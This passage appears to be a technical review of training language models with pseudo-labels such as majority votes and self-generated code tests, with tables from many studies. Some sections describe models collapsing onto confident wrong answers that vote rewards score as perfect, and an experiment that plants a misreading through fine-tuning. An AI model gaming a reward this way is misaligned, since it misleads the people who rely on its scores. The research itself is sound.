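| 4 | 1,800 | 57 points | 580 | 17.4% |
| 6 | 700 | 68 points | 320 | 14.8% |

The rule correctly identifies the best threshold but overestimates the strictest one, which barely improved on the untrained model's 14.5%. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the 700 remaining problems were too few and too alike.

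### Votes against the answer key

In the main comparison, Llama 3 8B was trained for two rounds with each source of labels. Before this training, the model solved 41.2% of GSM8K and 14.5% of MATH. The table gives accuracy for a single solution, generated by greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at each step), and for a vote among eight solutions.

| Training | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, vote | MATH, single | MATH, vote |
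|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled by a reward model | 50.1% | 61.3% | 18.1% | 22.6% |
| Imitating the majority's solutions | 56.7% | 62.6% | 17.0% | 20.2% |
| ScPO, vote labels | 63.9% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |
| Iterative RPO, gold labels | 64.3% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 26.9% |
| ScPO, gold and vote labels | 66.6% | 74.8% | 20.5% | 26.9% |

With single solutions, gold labels led majority-vote labels by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH. Both gaps are within sampling error for test sets of about 1,300 and 5,000 problems. On Llama 3.1 8B, gold labels led by 1.3 points on GSM8K but trailed by 0.3 on MATH.

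On GSM8K and MATH, the reward model ranked a wrong solution above a right one more often than the majority vote did, even though its training data had included the training problems from both benchmarks.

The design favoured the votes in two ways. Unlike Iterative RPO, ScPO trained on generated problems, which made up most of its data in the second round. The first round on GSM8K is a cleaner test because neither method used generated problems there, and the result was just as close, at 61.0% for votes and 61.4% for gold labels. ScPO also relied on some gold labels, because Prasad and colleagues held back about 800 problems from each training set and used their answers to tune the settings and choose the best checkpoint.

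They didn't test those 800 answers as training data or vary the number of gold labels, so the crossover point for mathematics is unknown. Results from reinforcement learning suggest that it may be low for some models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only eight problems with gold answers. They had first used gold answers to remove problems that were too easy or too hard for the model. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by 29.7 points, and a run with 2,048 problems was no better at the same stage of training. Llama 3.2 3B gained 10.8 points from eight problems.

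### What the votes don't improve

Gold labels had a larger lead when the trained models' answers were chosen by majority vote. With Llama 3, the lead was 1.5 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH. With Llama 3.1, it was 4.5 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH. Prasad and colleagues describe the Llama 3 gap as under 2 points, but the MATH gap in their own figures is larger.

A larger gap here makes sense. Vote labels train a model to give its majority answer on the first attempt, which makes single solutions more accurate. They do much less to change which answer has the majority, and on problems where the majority is wrong, they train the model towards the wrong answer.

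Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found the same pattern with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares solutions within a group. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with an answer key and once with majority votes among 16 solutions. After 20 steps, single-solution accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 26.2 points with the key and 23.7 with votes, but the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 solutions rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with the key and only to 77.2% with votes.

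After vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66 hardest-level problems where the base model's majority had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so it must have learned something from other problems that carried over to these.

### Why many wrong votes do little harm

Wilson and colleagues also explain how training can work despite the wrong votes. Each update sums gradients from hundreds of problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

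They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by scoring the same solutions in several ways and comparing the resulting updates with the one from gold labels. A cosine of 1 means that two updates point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and a negative value that they point in opposing directions. (These are estimates for very large batches, so sampling error can take them slightly above 1.)

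| Source of the marks | Share of marks wrong | Cosine with the gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Gold marks, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold marks, flipped by solution length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold marks, flipped by solution length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

These measurements show the difference between random and systematic mistakes more clearly than any so far. With the same share of wrong labels, random flips left the direction of training intact, while flips that depended on length destroyed most of it. Majority-vote mistakes behaved like the random ones. A model may get one problem wrong through a sign error and another through a misreading, so its mistakes have little in common, unlike those of a judge that favours long answers. The measurements concern GRPO, but DPO's first updates are also weighted sums of gradients for whole solutions, so the argument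 should apply to DPO too.

The agreement holds for a single update. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than random errors would, and the runs with the answer key still finished ahead.

### Gold labels and votes together

In the last row of the comparison table, Prasad and colleagues used the answer key for the original problems and votes for the generated ones, giving pairs with gold labels the full weight of 1. The combination beat gold labels alone by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH with Llama 3, and by 3.0 and 1.5 points with Llama 3.1. A developer who already has an answer key can therefore improve results by adding new problems with vote labels, without extending the key. It isn't clear how much of the gain depended on the votes being right, because nobody trained on the generated problems with correct answers.

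Votes are more useful when there is no answer key. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles whose solutions aren't public. Prasad and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on these puzzles and reworded versions of them, using votes among 16 attempts as labels. Attempts counted as agreeing only if their whole grids matched, which rarely happened by chance, and in the first round two matching grids were enough to keep a puzzle. The correlation between votes and correctness was 0.92.

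After two rounds, the share of puzzles solved rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, just above the 17.2% of the much larger Llama 3 70B. The larger model had not practised on the test puzzles, so this comparison is weak evidence of which model reasons better. Most of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

### Which problems survive the vote

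A model learns from votes only on problems that it gets right fairly often but not always. No answer reaches the threshold if its solutions give too many different answers, and if they all give the same answer, there is no rejected solution to pair with a chosen one.

The threshold removed far more of MATH than of GSM8K. In the first round, about 5,300 of GSM8K's 6,700 training problems produced pairs, but only about 600 of MATH's 6,700 did. Prasad and colleagues say that around a quarter of the MATH examples had a clear majority. The 600 problems are roughly that share of the 2,700 that produced gold-labelled pairs, but only 9% of the training set. Generated problems made up the shortfall, but they were presumably easier, since they had to pass the same vote.

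Lowering the threshold brings back difficult problems, but their labels are less reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of problems with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Using an answer key also excludes problems that the model never solves, unless the developer adds written solutions, as Pang and colleagues did. But it keeps problems where two of eight solutions are right, and these may be the most instructive.

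### Collapse onto confident wrong answers

Prasad and colleagues stopped after two rounds because a third gained less than half a point. Training for much longer can reduce accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using votes among 32 solutions as the reward and taking a new vote at every step. On two training sets, accuracy on new problems peaked about as high as it did when training with an answer key. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 competition problems, accuracy rose at the same rate as with the key for the first 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the run with the key kept improving.

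As accuracy fell, agreement among the solutions rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Majority voting gives this a perfect score because it rewards agreement regardless of correctness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, for the case of a single problem, that training on the vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Self-labelling by implicit reward amplifies early preferences in much the same way.

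Wang, Wang and colleagues observed collapse with a form of DPO. They trained models directly on the problems from several benchmarks, without the answers, and took a new vote among 32 solutions at each update. Their loss function produces smaller updates when the vote is split. The table shows the average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | After | Llama 3.2 3B, before | After |
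|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.7% | 62.9% | 40.3% | 58.4% |
| AMC | 22.0% | 32.3% | 18.5% | 34.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8% | collapsed | 0.3% | collapsed |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is harder. Both collapses happened where the model had been right less than 1% of the time. In the Qwen run, almost none of the vote labels were correct at any point, yet the share of solutions agreeing with the majority climbed towards 100%. The AIME 2024 results of 3.3% and 16.7% equal exactly one and five of the set's 30 problems, so the trained models had probably settled on a single answer to nearly every problem.

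Wrong majorities don't always lead to collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 32 problems chosen so that almost every initial majority was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the vote labels were right, but accuracy had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC, which weren't in the training data. This fits with the finding that wrong votes on different problems have little in common. The run was also short, and accuracy was measured on other problems, whereas the collapsed AIME 2025 models were tested on the problems they had been trained to answer wrongly.

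The simplest protection is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues recommend monitoring accuracy on a small set of problems with gold answers, so training on majority votes still needs some gold labels in practice. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), newer methods discard uncertain votes or intervene when correct answers begin to disappear from the samples. These methods can't detect a wrong answer that the model has favoured confidently from the start.

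### Votes beyond DPO

In August 2026, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, reported that training with majority votes matched a method with gold labels on Qwen3 models. Their method, test-time policy optimisation, isn't DPO and uses no preference pairs. It takes a vote among 64 solutions and treats the two sides differently:

- Solutions that agree with the majority go through self-distillation. A copy of the model acts as a teacher. It sees the majority answer and has its "thinking mode" on, which lets it reason at length. Training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.
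- Solutions that disagree receive a penalty through GRPO.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. The rival method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), shows the teacher the gold answer.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, gold labels | OPSD, gold labels | TTPO, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.6% | 35.7% | 39.7% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.0% | 57.5% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
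| Qwen3 8B | 58.6% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 62.6% |

The 0.2-point lead at 4B is effectively a tie, especially since each figure is the best from several checkpoints. Training on majority-vote labels also beat gold-label reinforcement learning at all three sizes, but so did OPSD, which suggests that self-distillation is the reason.

The penalty is often correct even when the majority vote is wrong. When the 1.7B model trained on AIME 2026, the majority was wrong on about 85% of the problems, but about 79% of the solutions that disagreed with a wrong majority were also wrong. In the 5–2–1 example, if the true answer is 36, penalising the solution ending in 9 is still correct, even though rewarding 18 is not. DPO can't separate the penalty from the reward, because every pair raises one solution relative to the other.

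The answer given to the teacher contributed very little. On AIME 2026, the 1.7B model scored 37.8% before training and 46.5% after TTPO. It scored 45.8% when the teacher was given no answer, and 46.4% with OPSD and gold answers. Most of the improvement must have come from the teacher's longer reasoning, which was available regardless of the labels. The similar scores with majority-vote and gold answers are therefore weak evidence that the votes are as good as gold answers.

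In another experiment, Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the 1.7B model on the AIME 2026 problems themselves and replaced the votes in TTPO with the real answers. The model did worse than it had with votes. So few of its solutions were correct that there was almost nothing to distil. The penalties for wrong solutions also shrank towards zero, because GRPO scores each solution against the average of its group, and almost the whole group was wrong.

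## Code with generated tests

A program gives an output for every input rather than a single final answer, so Jiao and colleagues set the expected outputs of their generated tests by a vote among sampled programs. More than a third of these tests were wrong, yet a model trained on pairs labelled this way did slightly better than one trained with the dataset's own tests. They attribute this to having about twice as many tests, and a control experiment partly supports that explanation.

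### Voting on outputs

Their method, pseudo-feedback preference optimisation (PFPO), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It has five steps for each problem:

1. A general language model writes about ten inputs.
2. The model in training writes ten programs. (In one version a stronger model writes them.)
3. A computer runs every program on every input, and the most common output for each input becomes the expected one.
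4. Each program gets a score, the share of these tests that it passes.
5. Two programs form a preference pair if the better one passes at least half of the tests and leads the other by a set amount.

Models are bad at giving the expected output when asked for it directly, though this would be a simpler method. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) checked such outputs on inputs where all of a problem's accepted programs agreed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the right output 44% of the time on one set of problems and 28% on another. The newer Qwen3.5-9B was right 59% and 50% of the time, respectively.

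As an example of PFPO, suppose the task is to count how many numbers in a list are at most $n$, and the model writes three programs. Program A is correct, B uses "less than" instead of "at most", and C counts repeated numbers only once.

| Program | [3, 3, 5], n = 4 | [1, 4, 8], n = 4 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Most common output | 2 | 2 | |

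Only A is correct, but the vote still gets both outputs right because B and C fail on different inputs. A becomes the chosen program and B or C the rejected one. If two of the three programs had misread "at most", the expected output for the second list would have been 1. Those two programs would then have passed both tests, and C would have failed both.

Jiao and colleagues don't require a chosen program to pass every test. Some of the tests are wrong, so for many problems no program would qualify.

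They also build step-level pairs from unfinished solutions. They cut a solution off after some of its lines, let the model finish it three times, and score the unfinished part by the average share of tests that the three finished programs pass. DPO then trains on pairs of unfinished solutions to the same problem, so the model learns which beginnings tend to lead to working programs. The scores must differ by more than 60 percentage points in ordinary DPO pairs and by more than 40 in step-level pairs, so A's lead of 50 points in the example would be enough only under the step-level rule.

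### Ten doubtful tests against five gold ones

The main comparison used DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5-Instruct and the 5,000 training problems from APPS, a programming dataset with three difficulty levels. The model was trained first with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions, then with DPO on its own programs for the same problems, with the programs labelled by either gold or generated tests. The table gives pass@1 in per cent. LiveCodeBench contains recent contest problems, while the problems in HumanEval and MBPP require only short, fairly easy functions.

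| Training | APPS | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.4 | 22.9 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| DPO, gold tests | 16.3 | 22.9 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| DPO, self-made tests | 16.8 | 24.2 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Step-level DPO, gold tests | 16.9 | 22.9 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| Step-level DPO, self-made tests | 17.4 | 23.4 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| PFPO, a stronger model's tests | 17.9 | 24.0 | 73.8 | 75.9 |

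Self-made tests gave better results than gold tests in seven of the eight direct comparisons. The exception was step-level DPO on HumanEval, where gold tests gave a score 0.6 points higher, a difference of one problem out of 164. Gold tests also did better on the hardest problems. With step-level DPO, they gave 6.1% against 5.4% on competition-level APPS problems and 1.3% against 0.7% on LiveCodeBench's hard problems. The model rarely solves such problems, so its votes on similar training problems are less likely to be right.

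All of these differences are small. With 5,000 problems in the APPS test set, each score has a standard error of about half a point, which is as large as the lead of self-made tests over gold tests. Jiao and colleagues tested only one base model on code and did not report how much scores varied between repeated runs. The safest reading is that the two kinds of test did about equally well.

"Self-made" also overstates the model's independence. GPT-4o wrote the APPS inputs, and Jiao and colleagues used the gold tests to remove GPT-4o's wrong solutions before SFT. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model could do as well without such help.

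### The test-number control

Jiao and colleagues checked the validity of the generated tests by running a correct program on each input and comparing its output with the expected one. The two outputs matched for 62.7% of the self-made tests and 82.4% of the stronger model's. But each problem had about ten self-made tests and an average of only 5.2 gold ones. For the control, they randomly removed self-made tests until no problem had more of them than gold tests, then repeated the step-level training.

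| Tests used for step-level DPO | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Gold | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Self-made, all | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Self-made, cut to the gold number | 14.8 | 21.1 |

With training sets of equal size, DPO using gold tests scored 2.1 points higher on APPS than DPO using self-generated tests, a difference of about three standard errors. Training on the smaller self-generated set left the model worse than it was before DPO.

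Jiao and colleagues conclude that a few self-made tests can't verify a program, while a larger number can. But the full self-made set also contained more correct tests, so this result doesn't show that quantity makes up for correctness. About 63% of its ten tests per problem were valid, or 6.2 tests, one more than in the gold set. After the cut, only about three valid tests remained, along with two wrong ones.

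Extra tests improve the labels by exposing more bugs and by reducing the effect of wrong tests. If each test has a one in five chance of revealing a certain bug, five tests miss it 33% of the time and ten miss it 11% of the time. Gold tests can therefore mislabel a program by missing a bug, even though every test is right. If 63% of tests were valid and the errors were independent, a correct program would pass at least half of five tests 73% of the time, and at least half of ten tests 88% of the time. Extra tests help less in practice because real errors cluster on problems where most of the programs are wrong, and more votes from the same programs don't help there.

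The runs with gold tests and those with self-made tests differed in other ways too. In the ordinary DPO run with gold tests, a chosen program had to pass every test and a rejected one had to fail at least one, so the two could differ in a single edge case. The self-made pairs had to differ by much more. Geng and colleagues found that wider gaps in quality help preference training up to a point, so the selection rule may have favoured the self-made tests. Of the two step-level runs, only the one with gold tests included an extra term that makes chosen text more probable.

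Jiao and colleagues could have settled much of this with one further experiment, in which they ran a correct program on the ten generated inputs and trained with its outputs as the expected ones. This would have given them as many gold tests as generated tests, on the same inputs. They already had the correct programs, which they used to check validity.

### Adding problems without tests

PFPO's practical advantage is that it can train on problems nobody has written tests for. Jiao and colleagues added 9,000 problems from one collection in a second round of training and 6,400 from another in a third. The APPS score rose from 17.4% to 18.0% and then 19.1%, and the LiveCodeBench score from 23.4% to 23.7% and then 24.3%. Starting with the stronger model's tests gave almost the same final scores, 19.1% on APPS and 24.6% on LiveCodeBench. The share of valid self-made tests rose to 66.8% in the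 second round and then stopped improving. No run used gold tests for the added problems, so it isn't clear how much better the results could have been with them.

In mathematics, PFPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH from 53.8% after SFT to 57.8%, and Mathstral 7B's from 61.4% to 68.6%. It used GPT-4o's answers as pseudo-labels in the first round and majority votes after that. Jiao and colleagues didn't train on the same problems with a gold answer key, so these gains don't show how the pseudo-labels compare with gold ones.

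### Choosing code and tests together

PFPO treats every test as equally trustworthy. Two other methods from 2024 use execution results to assess both the programs and the tests.

*CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. Every program and test starts with a score of 1. A program then gains points for each test it passes, more if the test has a high score, and a test gains points for each program that passes it. After ten rounds, the programs' scores determine the preference pairs. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B reached 83.5% on HumanEval after SFT and training on these pairs. One weakness is that a trivial test, which every program passes, ends up with one of the highest scores.

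Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, favour difficult tests instead. Their method has the model write several programs and several tests for a problem, runs every combination, and makes four choices:

- The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
- The chosen test is the hardest one that this program passes, meaning that the fewest programs pass it.
- The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
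- The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests, out of those that fail the rejected test.

DSTC then joins each program to its test, with a sentence between them saying that the code should satisfy the test. The chosen answer is a program with a test it passes, and the rejected answer is a program with a test it fails. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the order of the pair reliable, because a computer has checked both answers. But the computer checks only whether the program and test agree, so a wrong program can pass a wrong test that shares its mistake.

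To measure the quality of the pairs, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a much larger model, write new tests. By these tests, 51.9% of the chosen programs and 16.7% of the rejected ones were correct, and in 36.9% of pairs the chosen program was correct and the rejected one wrong. These figures imply that only 1.7% of pairs were in reverse order, while both programs were correct in 15.0% and both were wrong in 46.4%. In a simpler baseline, 26.2% of pairs were in the correct order and 4.2% were reversed. Reversed pairs were thus much rarer than pairs in which both programs were correct or both were wrong.

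The next table gives results for StarCoder2-15B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct. The average covers eight scores from HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that call many libraries, and HumanEval+ adds stricter tests to HumanEval.

| Model | Training | HumanEval+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | None | 62.2 | 47.5 |
| StarCoder2 15B | DPO, simpler pairs | 62.2 | 47.8 |
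| StarCoder2 15B | DPO, DSTC pairs | 66.5 | 49.2 |
| StarCoder2 15B | KTO, simpler data | 54.3 | 45.2 |
| StarCoder2 15B | KTO, DSTC data | 66.5 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | None | 70.1 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | DPO, DSTC pairs | 72.0 | 54.7 |

DSTC improved both models on average, and it prevented the damage that KTO did with the simpler data. But ordinary DPO with the simpler pairs did better on both versions of MBPP and on one part of BigCodeBench, and the 33-billion-parameter model lost a point on that same part, so the claim that DSTC beats the baselines on every benchmark is too strong. Removing the joined tests lowered the StarCoder2 average from 49.2 to 48.7, while removing the selection rules lowered it to 48.0, so choosing the pairs well mattered more. Liu and colleagues did not include a run with gold tests.

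### Generated and trusted tests since 2025

In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write both code and tests, using repeated rounds of SFT and DPO. To predict each test's expected output, the model reasons about the problem several times and takes the majority answer. Its scores rose from their starting values by about a fifth for code and a sixth for tests, but the main results compare training rounds rather than sources of labels.

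In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison with trusted tests, using reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train three models on APPS problems. In the simplest version, the model writes one set of tests before training begins, and a program earns a reward only if it passes all of them. ZeroCoder instead trains the model to write tests as well as code. It samples eight programs and eight tests, runs every program on every test, and looks for a group of programs and tests that agree. Programs in the group earn a reward. Tests earn one if a program from the group passes them and if they catch "mutants", copies of that program with small changes that usually break it.

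| Model | Before training | Fixed self-made tests | ZeroCoder, no gold labels | ZeroCoder, 10 gold problems | Gold tests and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.0 | 17.1 | 18.8–20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.4 | 29.6 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 34.7 | 31.1 | 35.1–39.8 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

The figures are averages over six code scores, and the ranges cover four rules for finding the group. ZeroCoder used ten gold problems, partly to readjust the rule before every step, and came within about a point of training on gold tests and solutions. Some of the six scores come from only 60 problems, so a one-point gap is too small to show which method is better.

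Fixed self-made tests made all three models worse, whereas Jiao and colleagues' self-made tests helped. Fan and colleagues had the model write expected outputs directly, without a vote among programs, and a correct program could lose its reward because of a single wrong test. The tests could also be too easy to pass. When Fan and colleagues assessed the untrained Qwen3 4B as a test writer on LiveCodeBench, 99.4% of its tests were valid, but each caught only 9.3% of the mutants on average. A test that nearly every program passes is useless as a label, even if it is correct. Removing the reward for catching mutants cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 42.2 to 35.3, almost back to its starting score.

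Variety in the tests matters even when the expected outputs come from a correct program. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write nearly correct programs and then inputs that break them. They took the expected outputs from a reference solution and kept a selection of tests that caught different bugs. Qwen3-32B reached 68.4% on LiveCodeBench after reinforcement learning with these tests, against 65.3% to 66.2% with four other sets of generated tests. Most of the gain came from the tests, and about half a point came from giving partial credit to programs that passed some of them. These scores are far above the 23% to 25% that Jiao and colleagues reported on older LiveCodeBench questions, so their 2024 results are now useful mainly for comparing sources of labels.

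Generated tests can also supplement gold ones. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, split each program into functions and labelled each function separately, using tests written by a strong code model. They kept only the tests that a correct program passed. Gold tests still determined the label for the whole program, and training used a version of KTO that rewards or penalises each function. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct scored 11.2% with DPO on gold tests, 11.6% with KTO on gold tests and 12.7% with the function tests added.

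Nechnech and colleagues emphasise relative gains over KTO of 5% to 12% on the hard part of BigCodeBench. That part has 148 problems, so the gains mean each model solved one or two more problems, although they say the advantage held across three random seeds.

Data from Nechnech and colleagues supports the idea that gold tests miss bugs. In the training set for the 3-billion-parameter model, about 1,400 of 11,440 programs passed all the gold tests but contained a function that failed a generated one. When they ignored the function labels in these cases, nearly all of the gain over KTO disappeared. To check whether the labels pointed to real faults, they took failing programs and replaced the functions marked as wrong with correct versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen functions.

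When GPT-5.4 mini was used as a judge in place of the tests, its labels matched the test results for 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. Training on its labels gave worse results than training on labels from the tests.

### When most programs share a misreading

Running code shows what a program does, but not whether it does what the problem asked. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most $n$" as "less than $n$", the mistake program B makes. The model then wrote its own problems and programs, ran the programs to get an answer key, and trained on the answers that matched the key.

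In the first round of one run, the key matched the misreading on all 431 problems of this kind that Chauhan and colleagues could check. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time on test questions where the two readings differ. In four runs where the original model, which didn't have the misreading, wrote the programs for the key, the trained model was right 23% to 58% of the time. The training was not DPO and the key came from one program instead of a vote, but a vote among programs with the same misreading would give the same key. Extra inputs wouldn't help, because the programs would produce the same outputs on those too.

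## How the base model and its size change the result

Chauhan and colleagues got different results from the same self-training method when they changed which model wrote the programs behind the answer key. The base model can matter as much when the labels come from another source. In experiments from 2025, plain DPO raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by one percentage point and cut another's from 88% to 27%.

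### Four sizes of one model

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same codebase, optimiser and learning rate for every method. SFT used gold solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, while DPO used pairs from "model self-play" on the same problems. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The last row shows a version of GRPO.

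| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SFT and DPO tied at 0.5B, SFT led by 5.3 points at 1.5B, and DPO led by 7.4 points at 7B. A small model probably learns a lot from imitating the gold solutions because its own are worse, whereas a larger model may already write better solutions than those in the training set. Consistent with this, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* that training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate solutions from GSM8K and MATH lowered its average over four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 45.7%, which they attribute to the quality of the solutions.

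Neither Li nor the documentation for oxRL, the codebase, explains how the self-play pairs were labelled. oxRL includes a function that checks GSM8K answers against the key, and using it would have given gold labels. It also includes SPIN, a method that always treats the model's own earlier outputs as the rejected answers and usually treats human-written ones as the chosen answers. With SPIN, the label would depend only on who wrote the answer. So this experiment compares preference training with imitation at different model sizes, but it can't show whether pseudo-labels work as well as gold ones.

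### Formatting, seeds and LoRA

The drop at 3B comes from the scoring. Li counted an answer only if it followed the expected format, and the untrained 3B model usually ignored the format. A looser rule, which accepts a number however the model presents it, gives a different picture. (These are Li's original runs, so the 3B figures differ slightly from those above.)

| Model | Strict format | Any format |
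|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SFT and DPO each lower the 3B model's score by about 20 points under the looser rule, although both seem to raise it under the strict rule. At 7B, DPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 7.4 points to 4.7, which is still about three standard errors. SimPO no longer ranks first.

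The 7B results also amount to one run per method. A bug in the training code fed every run the same data in the same order, whatever the random seed, so Li's repeated runs were copies of each other. After fixing the bug, Li retrained the 1.5B models with three different seeds, and SFT still led DPO, but Li didn't rerun the 7B models. At 3B, DPO had only two valid runs, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

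Li also changed the training method at 7B, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of training all the parameters as in the smaller models. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, but Li kept the rate the same, so SFT may have gained only 0.6 points at 7B because it hardly changed the model.

Li argues that LoRA can't explain the reversal, because full training and LoRA gave similar results at 3B. But the results from the original runs are suspiciously similar. SFT scored 18.04% and SimPO 6.90% under both tuning methods, so LoRA solved exactly as many problems as full training in each case. That could be chance, but it makes the check less convincing. Every model also came from the Qwen 2.5 family, so DPO could overtake SFT at a quite different size in Llama or Gemma.

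### Twenty versions of the loss

Li also trained the 1.5B model with plain DPO and 19 related losses, using five seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. None of the other losses was statistically significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

The evidence for such a small effect is weak. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, and Li used a strict threshold to allow for 19 comparisons. Five runs per method can't detect small differences under those conditions, because a rival would have needed a lead of roughly six points. ORPO, which combines a preference loss with SFT, led by 4.1 points, and DPO-Positive (DPOP) led by 3.9. Both discourage the model from making the chosen answer less probable. Li also reports that 12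 of the 20 losses ended with identical values under all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies that varied between seeds for every one of them.

The differences between methods almost vanished on harder problems. At 1.5B parameters, SFT, DPO, SimPO, KTO and reinforcement learning spanned 19 points on GSM8K, but all five scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH. With 5,000 test problems, the half-point spread on MATH is smaller than the standard error. The models had trained only on GSM8K, and Li gives no MATH score for the untrained model, so none of what they learned may have carried over to MATH.

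### How a good answer becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where preference training makes the chosen answer less probable. The DPO loss allows this as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Probabilities add up to 1, so other answers must gain what the pair loses, and those answers may be worse.

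Displacement can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, and stores another list for each word it can write. It scores a word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and a higher score means a higher probability. DPO moves $h$ towards the chosen word's list and away from the rejected word's.

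Suppose the model should prefer "No", whose list is $(2,1)$, to "Never", whose list is $(3,0)$. The update moves $h$ by the difference, $(2,1)-(3,0)=(-1,1)$.

| Word | Its numbers | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

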